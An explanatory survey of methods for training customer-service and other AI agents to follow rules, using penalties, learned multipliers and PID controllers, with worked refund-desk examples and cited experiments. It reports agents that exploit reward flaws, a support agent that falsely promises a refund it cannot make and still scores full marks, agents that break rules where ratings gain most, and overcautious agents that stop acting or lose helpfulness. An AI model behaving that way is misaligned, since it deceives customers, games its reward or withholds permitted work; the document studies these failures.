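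Rewards can reinforce the right behaviour only if the agent sometimes tries it. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped this, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its instructions, so every method that relied on rewards alone ended with zero success. A single demonstration raised success to 100%. The full method therefore begins with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour. When Li and Shi left out both the examples and the credits, penalties alone did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant.

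### Penalties on the customer-service benchmarks

Li and Shi also tried rule signals on airline tasks in the style of τ-bench, with less success. General rules of good procedure, such as confirming before making a call that changes data, led the agent into the inaction trap within a handful of training rounds. It learned to avoid unconfirmed changes by making no changes at all. Rules derived from the airline's own rule book, such as bans on modifying a basic-economy booking and on using a payment method missing from the customer's profile, avoided this collapse but did not beat training on the outcome alone. Average reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rule-book signals, compared with a rise from 0.09 to 0.50 over 20 rounds of outcome-only training.

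This result is only limited evidence against penalties, because τ-bench's outcome reward already reflects the rules. A penalty for modifying a basic-economy booking mostly repeats what the agent would learn from failing the task. The same penalty would add more to a reward based on customer satisfaction. The experiment does show that a penalty can do harm when it targets procedure in general but the task depends on something else, in this case working out which permitted change the customer wants.

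*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added several fixed penalties to training on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. The agent earns the main reward for completing a task. It loses 0.5 if it changes data without first authenticating the customer, 0.1 for a malformed tool call, 0.15 for each consecutive repeat of an identical call, and 0.0001 for every token beyond a length limit. A penalty only has to exceed what the agent gains by breaking the rule. A penalty of 0.5 would be too small to stop most refunds to insistent customers at the refund desk. Skipping a procedure usually gains little, so 0.5 is probably large enough for authentication, where asking for an email address rarely makes the agent fail the task.

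The method's main idea is to generate new training tasks from the agent's recent mistakes, and the results mostly reflect that:

| Training | Tasks solved, starting from the base model | Tasks solved, starting from a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 74.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 69.0% | 68.1% |
| SENTINEL | 74.9% | 78.1% |

Wang and colleagues never trained a version without the penalties, so the penalties' effect is unknown. To measure the effect of the authentication penalty, they would also have needed to count skipped authentications directly, because the benchmark's retail checks miss them. The fall from 74.3% to 68.1% shows that further training can make a good agent worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have repeated tool calls in loops or exploited flaws in the reward.

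### Rewarding attention to the rules

A fixed weight can also go on a bonus. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, wanted models to stop overlooking constraints when they plan, for example a traveller's budget or a request for Asian food. They run each response past the model twice, once with the constraints in the request and once with the constraints removed, and measure how much the model's word probabilities differ:

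reward = task success + α × KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities

If the constraints don't change the model's output, the divergence is zero and there is no bonus. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning requests, the share of plans that met every constraint rose from 45.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 56.1%. On BlocksWorld, where the model plans how to stack blocks, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.2%.

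The bonus needs no checker for individual rules, which would be useful for a long rule book, but it measures whether the constraints influence the model, not whether the model obeys them. An agent that read the refund rules and then did the opposite would also produce a large divergence. The task reward therefore has to favor obeying the rules. It does in these benchmarks, because a plan that breaks a constraint fails, but a reward based on customer ratings would favor breaking the rules.

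The weight also has to be small. Qi and colleagues found that on BlocksWorld the bonus helped for α between 0.001 and 0.005 and worked best at 0.002. At 0.01, accuracy fell far below that of ordinary training. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising it at the expense of the task. The useful range is wide enough to find by experiment, but a developer who guesses the weight could get worse results than with no bonus.

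### When a fixed weight is large enough

At the refund desk, the right penalty weight is visible in the table of scores. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, looked for a general guarantee. Their setting is a chatbot that must be helpful without giving harmful answers. A cost model scores each answer for harm, and the operator sets a limit d on the average cost. The penalty applies only to the excess:

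objective = average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0)

Here λ is the fixed penalty weight. An agent that stays under the limit pays nothing, however close to the limit it comes.

Their theorem says that if rewards are at most R in size and λ is at least R/ε, the best solution exceeds the limit by no more than ε. It also earns at least as much reward as the best solution that respects the limit strictly. The proof is short. Suppose the best solution exceeded the limit by more than ε. Its penalty would then be greater than λ × ε, which is at least R, so its objective would be below zero. But the best solution that respects the limit pays no penalty, and its objective is at least zero. It would therefore have been the better choice, which is a contradiction. (The last step assumes that average reward cannot be negative. If it can, the same argument needs a weight twice as large.)

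The theorem's weight is usually larger than necessary. Suppose the refund desk tolerates 5 unauthorized refunds per 100 customers. Scores there never exceed 0.9, so the theorem would require a weight of 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 to keep the excess within one percentage point. But any weight above 0.8 gives the exact answer. Each refund beyond the fifth adds 0.8 in satisfaction but incurs a larger penalty, and the first five incur none, so the agent makes exactly five and satisfaction averages 0.74. If the desk tolerated 20, the insistent customers would receive 10 and customers who gain only 0.4 would receive the rest, so a weight above 0.4 would be enough. In general, a fixed weight of this form gives the constrained optimum once it exceeds the satisfaction that one more violation would gain at the limit.

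With a limit of zero, the excess is the number of violations, so the formula is the same as the ordinary penalty at the start of this section. The two differ when the limit is above zero. The ordinary penalty also applies to the first five refunds, which is why it could only produce 10 refunds or none.

Both results describe the best possible solution, which training may not find. They also concern the average, so an individual answer can still be harmful, as Pandit and colleagues state. They chose λ by experiment rather than calculating it from the theorem. With values tuned between 3 and 10, a little under half of the answers to jailbreak prompts (requests written to trick the model into harmful answers) were safe. With λ fixed at 30, all of them were safe, but the model also lost many helpful answers because it was heavily penalized for borderline ones. A large weight looks harmless in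 the refund desk example because that example has no borderline cases.

The team trained four versions and had people judge the answers, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the cost model. They compared against Safe RLHF, which adjusts the penalty's weight during training.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Adjusted during training | 64.0% | 59.2% |
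| Safe RLHF's | Fixed, on the excess only | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adjusted during training | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed, on the excess only | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty did better with either cost model, and helpfulness rose along with safety. But its lead in safe answers was about 18 percentage points with the new cost model and only 6 with the old one. Much of its benefit therefore depended on how accurately the cost model detected violations. The test prompts came from the same in-house collection as the new cost model's training data, which probably inflates the results in the last two rows.

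A company can't work out the right weight for its own support desk from the theorem or these experiments. The weight depends on how much a concession customers are not owed raises their satisfaction, and that can change after training begins. If insistent customers at the refund desk became angrier and rated a refusal at 0 instead of 0.1, giving in would gain 0.9. A weight of 0.85 had stopped every unauthorized refund, but it would then be too low to stop any of the 10 that go to these customers.

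## Violation limits enforced by a learned multiplier

A company can usually say how many undeserved refunds it will tolerate, even if it doesn't know how much each one raises satisfaction. It can then set a violation limit, the highest average violation rate it accepts. Training adjusts the penalty weight, called a multiplier, to keep the agent within that limit. The multiplier rises while the agent's violation rate is above the limit and falls while it is below. Where angrier customers made a fixed weight of 0.85 too low, a multiplier would rise to about 0.9 without the developer adjusting it.

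### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps, each with a state. In a support conversation, the state consists of the instructions, order data and messages the agent has seen so far. At each step the agent takes an action, such as sending a message or paying a refund. The next state depends on chance, mostly because the customer's reply is uncertain. A reward measures how well things went.

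A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit on its average. For a company rule, the cost can simply be the violation signal, and the task becomes:

maximize average satisfaction, subject to average violations per conversation ≤ d

Here d is the violation limit. Both averages cover all customers, their possible replies and the agent's random choices. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses only costs of 0 or 1, because the limit is then an easily understood rate.

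The best behaviour under a limit may have to be random. Suppose the refund desk's limit is 2 unauthorized refunds per 100 customers. An unauthorized refund raises satisfaction most when it goes to an insistent customer, so the best agent gives one to each of the 10 insistent customers with 20% probability. Average satisfaction is then 0.70 + 2 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.716.

### From a limit to a multiplier

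The standard way to solve such a problem is to fold the limit into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

L = average satisfaction − λ × (violation rate − d)

The multiplier λ can be zero or any positive number. Suppose the agent's behaviour is fixed first and an opponent then picks the λ that minimises L. If the violation rate is above d, the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the rate is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L is just the average satisfaction. The agent therefore does best against this opponent by choosing the behaviour with the highest average satisfaction within the limit.

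Training works in the opposite order. It finds the best behaviour for a given λ, then looks for the λ at which this best value is lowest. When the agent may act randomly, both orders lead to the same value, as the refund desk illustrates:

| Multiplier | Who gets an unauthorized refund | Unauthorized refunds per 100 | Value of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Everyone without a claim | 40 | 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.824 |
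| 0.6 | Customers who insist | 10 | 0.78 − 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.732 |
| 0.8 | Any share of those who insist | 0 to 10 | 0.716 |
| 1.0 | Nobody | 0 | 0.70 + 1.0 × 0.02 = 0.720 |

The lowest value is 0.716, at a multiplier of 0.8, and it equals the best satisfaction within the limit. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best average satisfaction rises as the limit is loosened, so allowing one more unauthorized refund per 100 customers would raise it by 0.8 / 100, or 0.008.

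Training searches for this multiplier with a simple update after each batch of conversations:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (violation rate − d))

Between updates, the agent trains on satisfaction minus λ for each violation, exactly as it would with a fixed penalty.

However, as with a fixed weight of exactly 0.8, the agent has no reason to settle at 2 refunds. If the multiplier is slightly below 0.8, the agent does best by making all 10, which is 8 over the limit, so the multiplier rises. If it is slightly above 0.8, the agent does best by making none, which is 2 below the limit, so the multiplier falls, but only a quarter as fast. An agent that adapted fully between updates would therefore make 10 unauthorized refunds in about one round out of five and none in the others. The average over training would be exactly 2, but the company has to deploy a single version of the agent, and each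 version would make either 10 or none.

A KL term smooths out this jump, as it does with a fixed penalty. With the KL weight of 0.2 and the 10% starting rate used earlier, the violation rate reaches 2 in 100 at a multiplier of about 0.73. About 1.4 of those 2 refunds go to insistent customers and 0.6 to customers who would have accepted a refusal.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought the method to language models in *Safe RLHF*, to make a chatbot helpful without giving harmful answers. They asked crowdworkers to rank answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Separating the questions raised agreement between raters from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety. One model learned to predict helpfulness, and its output served as the reward. Another learned to predict harm, and its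 output served as the cost, which was positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

Dai and colleagues first required that the cost of every answer not exceed zero. They then relaxed this to a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee a limit on every possible answer. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give the same reason and note that many later methods also limit the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists some that replace the average with a stronger guarantee. Averaging a graded cost also allows a very harmless answer to offset a harmful one. With a violation signal of 0 or 1, obeying the rule in one conversation cannot produce a negative cost that offsets a violation in another.

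Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful than the original. The multiplier was not the only cause of these improvements, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with prompts, added the successful ones to the training set and collected new ratings.

A separate experiment compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more favored harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer to the multiplier's results but still did worse, with GPT-4 as the judge. Trying several weights makes this a fairer test than most. However, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would make the same behavior optimal, so the multiplier's advantage must come from how it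 changes during training or from falling between the weights the team tried. In a later comparison by Pandit and colleagues, a fixed penalty on the excess beat Safe RLHF, which also suggests that a changing weight is not essential.

The multiplier method can make a model too cautious. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, applied it to three newer models while testing their own method. On Mistral 7B, GPT-4o rated the multiplier method's helpfulness at 3.40, while the other four methods scored between 4.73 and 4.97. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had the second-best helpfulness rating of the five.

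### Why the multiplier swings, and how a PID controller damps it

A real agent changes slowly, which adds a second cause of swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this cause with control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and cruise control. The simple update adds up past excesses, so the multiplier keeps rising while violations are above the limit, even if they are already falling quickly. The multiplier is therefore highest when the violation rate returns to the limit, and it pushes the rate far below it. The multiplier then falls while the rate is below the limit, and the cycle starts again.

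Engineers call this integral control, and they usually combine it with two other terms to make a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. Stooke and colleagues set the multiplier to:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in violations)

The excess is the current violation rate minus the limit, and the developer chooses the three K constants. The proportional term shrinks with the excess, so the penalty eases before the violation rate reaches the limit. The derivative term raises the penalty when violations increase, even if they are still within the limit. It ignores decreases, so it never slows an improvement. The integral term is still necessary because the other two vanish once violations are steady at the limit, where the agent still needs a penalty.

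Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to reach a target without touching hazards. With the simple update, the number of hazard contacts oscillated in most environments. A larger step size stopped the oscillation but also lowered the reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term reduced the oscillation and kept the reward high over a wide range of settings.

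*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between a PID multiplier and the simple one on its robot tasks, even after considerable tuning. There are good theoretical reasons to try a PID controller for a support agent, but it may not help.

A large multiplier can make each training step too big, so a common adjustment is to divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to images, does this too. It also estimates the cost with a moving average and updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier above zero. The right multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. If the refund desk scored satisfaction from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the right multiplier would be 8, and a controller tuned for the old scale would take much longer to reach it.

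### Meituan's voucher limit

The most direct test in customer support is the food-delivery agent of Gao and colleagues, who call their method InteractCS-RL. The limit is their voucher budget of 30% of conversations. Each turn of a conversation receives:

reward = customer's final satisfaction + judge's score for the turn − λ × (1 if the agent issues a voucher, otherwise 0)

The judge is a language model that checks whether the turn suits the customer and the stage of the conversation, and whether it follows the company's procedures. A PID controller updates the multiplier, which starts at zero and cannot exceed 5:

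new λ = λ + K_P × excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest change in the excess

This rule resembles the one from Stooke and colleagues, but it adds the controller's output to the old multiplier instead of replacing the multiplier with that output, so every term accumulates. As written, the K_P term acts as the simple update, and the K_D term provides the damping that Stooke and colleagues get from the proportional term.

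The controller responded to the limit during training. Gao and colleagues show one run with a limit of 30% and another with a limit of 20%. In both, the agent issued many vouchers at first, cut back sharply over the first 40 steps as the penalty rose, and then gradually issued more. The 30% run settled at about 28% after a single spike in the penalty. The 20% run reached its limit again around step 60, which set off another spike, and ended at about 20%.

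For the final tests, the team ran each agent three times through 80 simulated customers in two groups. The harder group had more uncooperative customers, most of whom insisted on a full refund, which the agent had no power to give. Customers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Satisfaction, harder group | Vouchers, harder group | Satisfaction, easier group | Vouchers, easier group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
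| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% | 2.12 | 70.4% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% | 2.32 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on past conversations | 2.00 | 41.7% | 2.16 | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full method | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on past conversations | 2.15 | 45.0% | 2.13 | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full method | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |

The trained agents issued far fewer vouchers than the large general models and still satisfied customers more. Meituan's LongCat-Flash gave a voucher in nearly every conversation, but its satisfaction score was only slightly above 2, so vouchers alone evidently did little for these customers. The trained agents also finished every conversation in the required format and solved more tasks on τ²-bench than the untrained models, though they had not been trained on it.

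### How much the multiplier contributed

To isolate the effect of the multiplier, Gao and colleagues trained three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter agent and tested them on the harder group. The version without a cost term issued vouchers in 38.8% of conversations, with a satisfaction of 2.60. The version with a fixed penalty issued them in 24.6%, with a satisfaction of 2.52. A version with a simpler multiplier update and no PID controller issued them in 34.5%. The full method issued them in 30.8% and had the highest satisfaction, 2.74.

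Gao and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty is too rigid and that the PID controller brings the agent close to the limit. The results support this only weakly. Of the four versions, only the one with the fixed penalty stayed below 30%. The full method missed the limit in both groups, by less than one percentage point in the harder group and by almost five in the easier one. Only the larger model met the limit.

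The differences are also small compared with the noise. Eighty customers and three test runs make 240 conversations, 30% of which is 72. The full method issued about 74 vouchers, and the version without the PID controller issued about 83. Chance alone would typically shift a count like this by about seven, so a difference of nine is weak evidence of the controller's effect. The 14-point gap between no penalty and the fixed penalty is too large for chance to explain.

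The full method scored 0.14 higher on satisfaction than the version without a cost term, and its score varied by about 0.10 between test runs. The lead is odd in any case, because a limit only takes options away, so removing it should not lower the best satisfaction the agent can reach. The agents were also training for the judge's score, which may explain part of the lead. The rest may be luck, because the three runs tested the same trained agent and do not show how much a second round of training would have differed.

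The comparison may also have been unfair to the fixed penalty. Gao and colleagues don't report its size or indicate that they tried more than one. The agent trained with it issued vouchers in 24.6% of conversations when 30% would be allowed, so the penalty was too large, and a smaller one might have matched the full method. The experiment does show that a multiplier is convenient in practice, because the team could specify the limit and get near it without searching for a weight.

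The misses may come partly from a change in the model that played the customers, from Qwen2.5-32B in training to DeepSeek-V3.2 in the tests. The multiplier can correct the agent only during training. Once the agent is in use, its behavior is fixed, so if real customers push harder than the simulated ones, the violation rate will rise and nothing will bring it back down. A company can allow for this by training with a stricter limit than it needs.

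### A limit on vouchers is not a rule about who may have one

The voucher budget ignores whether a customer has a good claim. A similar limit on refunds would lead the agent to refund some customers who aren't entitled to one and refuse some who are. Suppose the company capped refunds at 60 per 100 customers, exactly the number who are entitled to one. A refund raises an entitled customer's score by 0.7 but an insistent customer's by 0.8. To maximize satisfaction, the agent would therefore refund the 10 customers who insist and 50 of the entitled ones, and refuse the other 10 entitled customers. It would stay within the cap, and its average satisfaction would be 0.71, compared with 0.70 for following the rules.

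In Gao and colleagues' method, only the judge's score concerns who deserves a voucher. The judge gives a turn no credit for following procedure if the agent offers a voucher before it has enough information, admits fault without evidence or offers a second voucher. In one published example, the judge gave zero to an agent that offered an angry customer a 10-dollar coupon to calm them before establishing who was responsible for the delay. This score has a fixed weight in the reward, unlike the budget, whose multiplier grows until the agent complies. A large enough gain in satisfaction can therefore outweigh the bonus for following the rule on who deserves a voucher.

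The limit counts only vouchers, so it misses promises. In a conversation that Gao and colleagues present as a success, a customer calls the food terrible, refuses to send photos and demands money back. The trained agent never issues a voucher, but it ends by saying "I will initiate the refund process immediately", even though its instructions state that it cannot make refunds. The agent received full marks for logic, although the marking scheme lists refund promises as a fault.

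To limit unauthorized concessions, a company would have to apply the multiplier to a different signal, which equals 1 only when a voucher, refund or promise breaks the rules. The mathematics would stay the same, but such a signal would be hard to produce, and Gao and colleagues did not test one.

### How GRPO distorts the multiplier

GRPO can interfere with a multiplier because it rescales the rewards within each group of rollouts. Girgis and colleagues studied two ways of combining the reward and the violations. A developer can subtract the penalty from the reward and then normalize the total, or normalize the reward and the violations separately, as Li and Shi do, before combining them.

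Suppose the refund desk's agent handles a customer who is not entitled to a refund but would accept a refusal. In four rollouts, it pays twice, with a satisfaction score of 0.9 each time, and refuses twice, with a score of 0.5 each time. If the penalty is subtracted before normalization, a payment scores 0.9 − λ and a refusal still scores 0.5. These scores are equal at λ = 0.4, where the payment's advantage switches sign. If satisfaction and violations are normalized separately, a payment's advantage is +1 for satisfaction and +1 for violations, so its combined advantage is 1 − λ.

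| Multiplier | Advantage of paying, penalty subtracted first | Advantage of paying, signals normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.39 | +1 | +0.61 |
| 0.41 | −1 | +0.59 |
| 0.80 | −1 | +0.20 |
| 1.20 | −1 | −0.20 |

In the first method, raising the multiplier from 0 to 0.39 changes nothing, and the next small step reverses the whole update. This makes the controller's job much harder, because its adjustments have either no effect or a drastic one. In the second method, the pressure to pay weakens steadily and reverses at 1. (Girgis and colleagues scale their weights so that the weight on the reward and the multipliers add up to 1. The reversal then comes when the two weights are equal, at 0.5 each.)

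Their analysis explains the jump. When the penalty is subtracted first, the multiplier that training actually applies is

effective multiplier = λ × standard deviation of violations / standard deviation of the total

The denominator depends on λ. In the example, it shrinks towards zero as λ approaches 0.4, so the effective weights on satisfaction and violations both become very large and almost cancel. With several rules, all rules share this denominator, so changing one rule's multiplier also changes the influence of the others.

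Subtracting the penalty before normalizing can also make a tiny penalty far too strong. Suppose all four rollouts end with the same satisfaction, but two of them skip the identity check. Their totals then differ only by the penalty, which normalizing scales to the same size whether the multiplier is 5 or 0.01. This probably explains a result from a small grid game in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. With the penalty subtracted first, even a fixed weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated steps onto lava. With learned multipliers and a 1% violation limit, subtracting first drove violations to almost zero early on, and the agent reached the goal less reliably. Normalizing the reward and penalty separately let the agent use its allowance and do better at the task.

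Separate normalization can hide how much more a refund matters to one customer than to another. For a customer who insists, satisfaction might be 0.9 after a payment and 0.1 after a refusal, twice the gain of the customer in the example. With two payments and two refusals, the advantage of paying is still 1 − λ. Subtracting first would preserve the difference, because paying would stop being favored at λ = 0.4 for the first customer and at λ = 0.8 for the insistent one. An agent allowed a few violations would then commit them where they raise satisfaction most. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalization does not exactly preserve the original objective. For a company that wants as few unauthorized refunds as possible, steadier training probably matters more than using the remaining violations efficiently.

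The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes, with a target of 99% compliance for each of three rules. In the ordinary test scenes, separate normalization raised compliance with the rule about staying on drivable ground from 88.7% to 92.8%, still below the target. It also raised the overall driving score from 0.743 to 0.774, but the car made less progress along its route.

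Gao and colleagues subtract the penalty before normalizing, so this distortion can affect their voucher agent. The jump is probably less abrupt than at the refund desk, because they normalize over all the turns in a group and the judge's scores add variation.

### Limits that training cannot meet

A learned multiplier works only if some useful behaviour satisfies the limit. If none does, the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the reward. Girgis and colleagues warn that a single unreachable limit can stall progress on all the others. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, they rewarded short answers and required a minimum share of correct ones. They had to set this minimum according to each model's ability, at 75%, 90% and 95% for the small, medium and large models. All three models met their minimum on the training problems but fell short on new ones, getting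 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7% right.

False alarms can prevent an agent that follows the rules from meeting a reasonable limit. Suppose the refund desk's violation signal wrongly flags 5% of permitted refunds, and the limit is 2 violations. An agent that follows the rules perfectly and pays 60 customers appears to commit 3 violations, so the multiplier rises. When it reaches 14, the expected penalty for a permitted refund is 5% of 14, or 0.7, which equals the satisfaction the refund adds. The agent then starts to refuse customers who are entitled to their money, and it meets the limit only when it refuses 20 of the 60. A limit of zero is even more dangerous, because the violation rate can never fall below zero, so the simple update can never lower the multiplier.

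A ceiling on the multiplier, like the ceiling of 5 that Gao and colleagues use, prevents this collapse. At the refund desk, the expected penalty for a permitted refund would rise no higher than 0.25, and all 60 entitled customers would still be paid. The apparent rate would stay at 3 in 100 and the multiplier would stay at its ceiling, so the developer would know to check the signal or the limit before training further.

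## What a limit on the average rate does not prevent

A violation limit lets the agent break the rules a certain number of times per 100 conversations, and training teaches it to do so where each violation raises satisfaction most. At the refund desk with a limit of 2, the agent therefore gives both unauthorized refunds to insistent customers.

None of these 40 customers is entitled to a refund under the company rules, but the trained agent gives one to a fifth of those who insist and to none of those who accept a refusal. Suppose 10 of the 30 customers who used to accept a refusal learn this and start insisting. The agent then gives in to a fifth of 20 customers instead of 10, so the desk makes 4 unauthorized refunds per 100 customers, twice its limit. Further training would bring the number back to 2, but customers would still have a better chance of a refund if they insisted.

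A separate limit for each kind of customer would treat them more equally. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) goes further and uses a separate multiplier for each state. The multiplier is zero where the limit makes no difference, finite where the limit restricts the agent, and infinite where no behaviour could meet it. With a 2% limit for each group at the refund desk, the multipliers would be 0 for entitled customers, 0.4 for those who accept a refusal and 0.8 for those who insist. Everyone without a claim would have the same 2% chance of a refund, and average satisfaction would be 0.704 instead of 0.716. Deciding which conversations count as alike is hard, because the state of a real conversation includes everything both sides have written.

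### Small and large violations

A violation signal of 0 or 1 gives a 5-dollar voucher and a 500-dollar refund equal weight. If customers rate larger concessions more highly, the agent will use its allowed violations on the most expensive ones. A company can avoid this by using the amount of money given away as the signal and limiting the average loss per conversation. The multiplier works as before, but the best agent now gets the most satisfaction per dollar.

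Limiting only the money lost to improper refunds can increase the number of violations. Suppose that, among customers at the refund desk without a valid claim, each insistent one wants 20 dollars and each of the others wants 5. Refunding two insistent customers costs 40 dollars and adds 1.6 to total satisfaction. If the only limit is 40 dollars per 100 customers, the agent does better by refunding eight customers who would have accepted a refusal, which adds 3.2. The company loses the same amount, but the agent breaks the rules eight times instead of twice. A company that wants to control both the money lost and the number of violations needs two limits, each with its own multiplier.

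Separate limits also make sense for rules that protect different things. Skipping an identity check may do no harm in most conversations but give a stranger access to someone's account in one. Under a single limit on all violations, the agent could use its whole allowance to skip identity checks if that raised satisfaction most. *CAPO* (2026), a method for automatically improving an agent's instructions, sets one limit on unnecessary tool use and another on how often the agent asks for a human, with a multiplier for each.

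Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, set separate limits on entering hazards, touching vases and knocking vases into motion for a simulated car that had to reach targets. With all three limits at zero, the car achieved almost nothing, scoring −0.3. Loosening only the limit on moving vases raised the score to 6.6, while loosening either of the others alone raised it to just over 2. A company could use the same approach to find out which of its rules lowers satisfaction the most.

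Even a limit in money is only a limit on the average, so one conversation can go far over it if others stay under. In another of their driving tasks, Moghimi and Ávila Pires set a cost limit of 25 per episode. A car trained to keep its average cost within the limit averaged 24.4, but it exceeded 25 in 36% of episodes, with an average cost of 46 in those. They then penalized only the excess in each episode:

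average of max(cost of the episode − 25, 0)

The car now exceeded the limit in 9% of episodes, and its score hardly fell (33.3, down from 34.0). This method takes the excess in each episode and then averages, whereas the formula of Pandit and colleagues averages first and then takes the excess. If one conversation loses 40 dollars and another loses nothing, the average is 20, so their formula gives no excess over a limit of 25. Taking the excess first gives 15 dollars for one conversation and 0 for the other, an average of 7.50. But on two of the tasks with walking and running robots, the change left the robots exceeding the limit about as often as before or more often, although usually by little.

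*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to harmful text. It counted only costs above zero, so very harmless answers could not offset harmful ones as they can in Safe RLHF. With one 7-billion-parameter model, 96.1% of answers were judged safe, compared with 90.6% for Safe RLHF, and helpfulness also improved. However, the cost model that judged these answers had also supplied the training signal. When GPT-4 judged answers to a largely different set of prompts, it rated only 72% of them safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF, and it preferred the new method's answers.

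Pandit and colleagues decided against a limit on every single answer because they expected training to become brittle if it depended on the worst answer. Penalizing the excess in each answer avoids that problem because the penalty is still averaged across answers, so no single answer dominates it.

### A limit of zero

Setting the limit to zero removes the budget, but much of the theory behind the multiplier then no longer applies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that searching for a multiplier finds the best value within the limit if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, which means that some behaviour has a violation rate strictly below the limit. No violation rate can be below zero, so the condition fails when the limit is zero.

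Slater's condition also keeps the multiplier from growing too large. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) gives this bound:

best multiplier ≤ (best satisfaction within the limit − satisfaction of a behaviour strictly inside it) / distance of that behaviour from the limit

At the refund desk with a limit of 2 in 100, an agent that always follows the rules is 0.02 below the limit and averages 0.70. The best agent averages 0.716. The bound on the multiplier is therefore (0.716 − 0.70) / 0.02 = 0.8, which equals the correct multiplier. With a limit of zero, the formula becomes 0 / 0 and gives no bound.

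Violations can still stop. Without a KL term, any multiplier above 0.8 is enough at the refund desk, whatever the limit. But when the limit is zero, the simple update never lowers the multiplier, and a KL term keeps the violation rate above zero, so the multiplier keeps rising. With the KL weight of 0.2 used earlier, each increase of about 0.46 in the multiplier cuts the rate of giving in to insistent customers roughly tenfold, but no finite multiplier brings it to zero. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that without Slater's condition, no method can ensure zero violations when an agent learns from another system's recorded conversations.

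Experiments show the same problem. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers to heat a house with as little energy as possible while never letting it get too warm or too cold. Some discomfort was unavoidable, because the house had no cooling and a test could begin at an uncomfortable temperature. In all ten training runs, the multiplier ended at its ceiling of 100. A multiplier held at its ceiling acts as a fixed penalty weight, which the developer sets by choosing the ceiling.

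*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) describes a coding model with a limit on how many clarifying questions it may ask per task. With a limit of 0.5 or 0.75, the multiplier rose early and then settled. With a limit of zero, the model never complied in 80 rounds of training. Moghimi and Ávila Pires had the same problem because they required the average excess to be zero, so they allowed a small tolerance to let the multiplier fall again. Without the tolerance, the score was 13.3 instead of 28.4.

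A small positive limit is therefore easier to train with, even for a company that wants no violations at all. But it changes the goal, because the agent has no incentive to reduce violations below the limit. The company could instead use a fixed penalty weight on violations that is larger than any possible gain in satisfaction, or cap the multiplier at a value chosen with the same care.

### Violations too rare to learn from

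As violations become rare, fewer of them appear in training. If an agent breaks a rule in 1 conversation out of 100, the probability that a group of 8 rollouts contains a violation is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, every rollout has the same violation score, so the update contains no information about the rule. If the agent breaks the rule in 1 conversation out of 1,000, only 0.8% of groups contain a violation.

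The satisfaction reward also can't reinforce a forbidden refund that the agent never tries, so a rare violation may stay rare. But other updates could indirectly make it more common. Training keeps rewarding refunds to entitled customers, and that may make the agent more likely to refund everyone else too.

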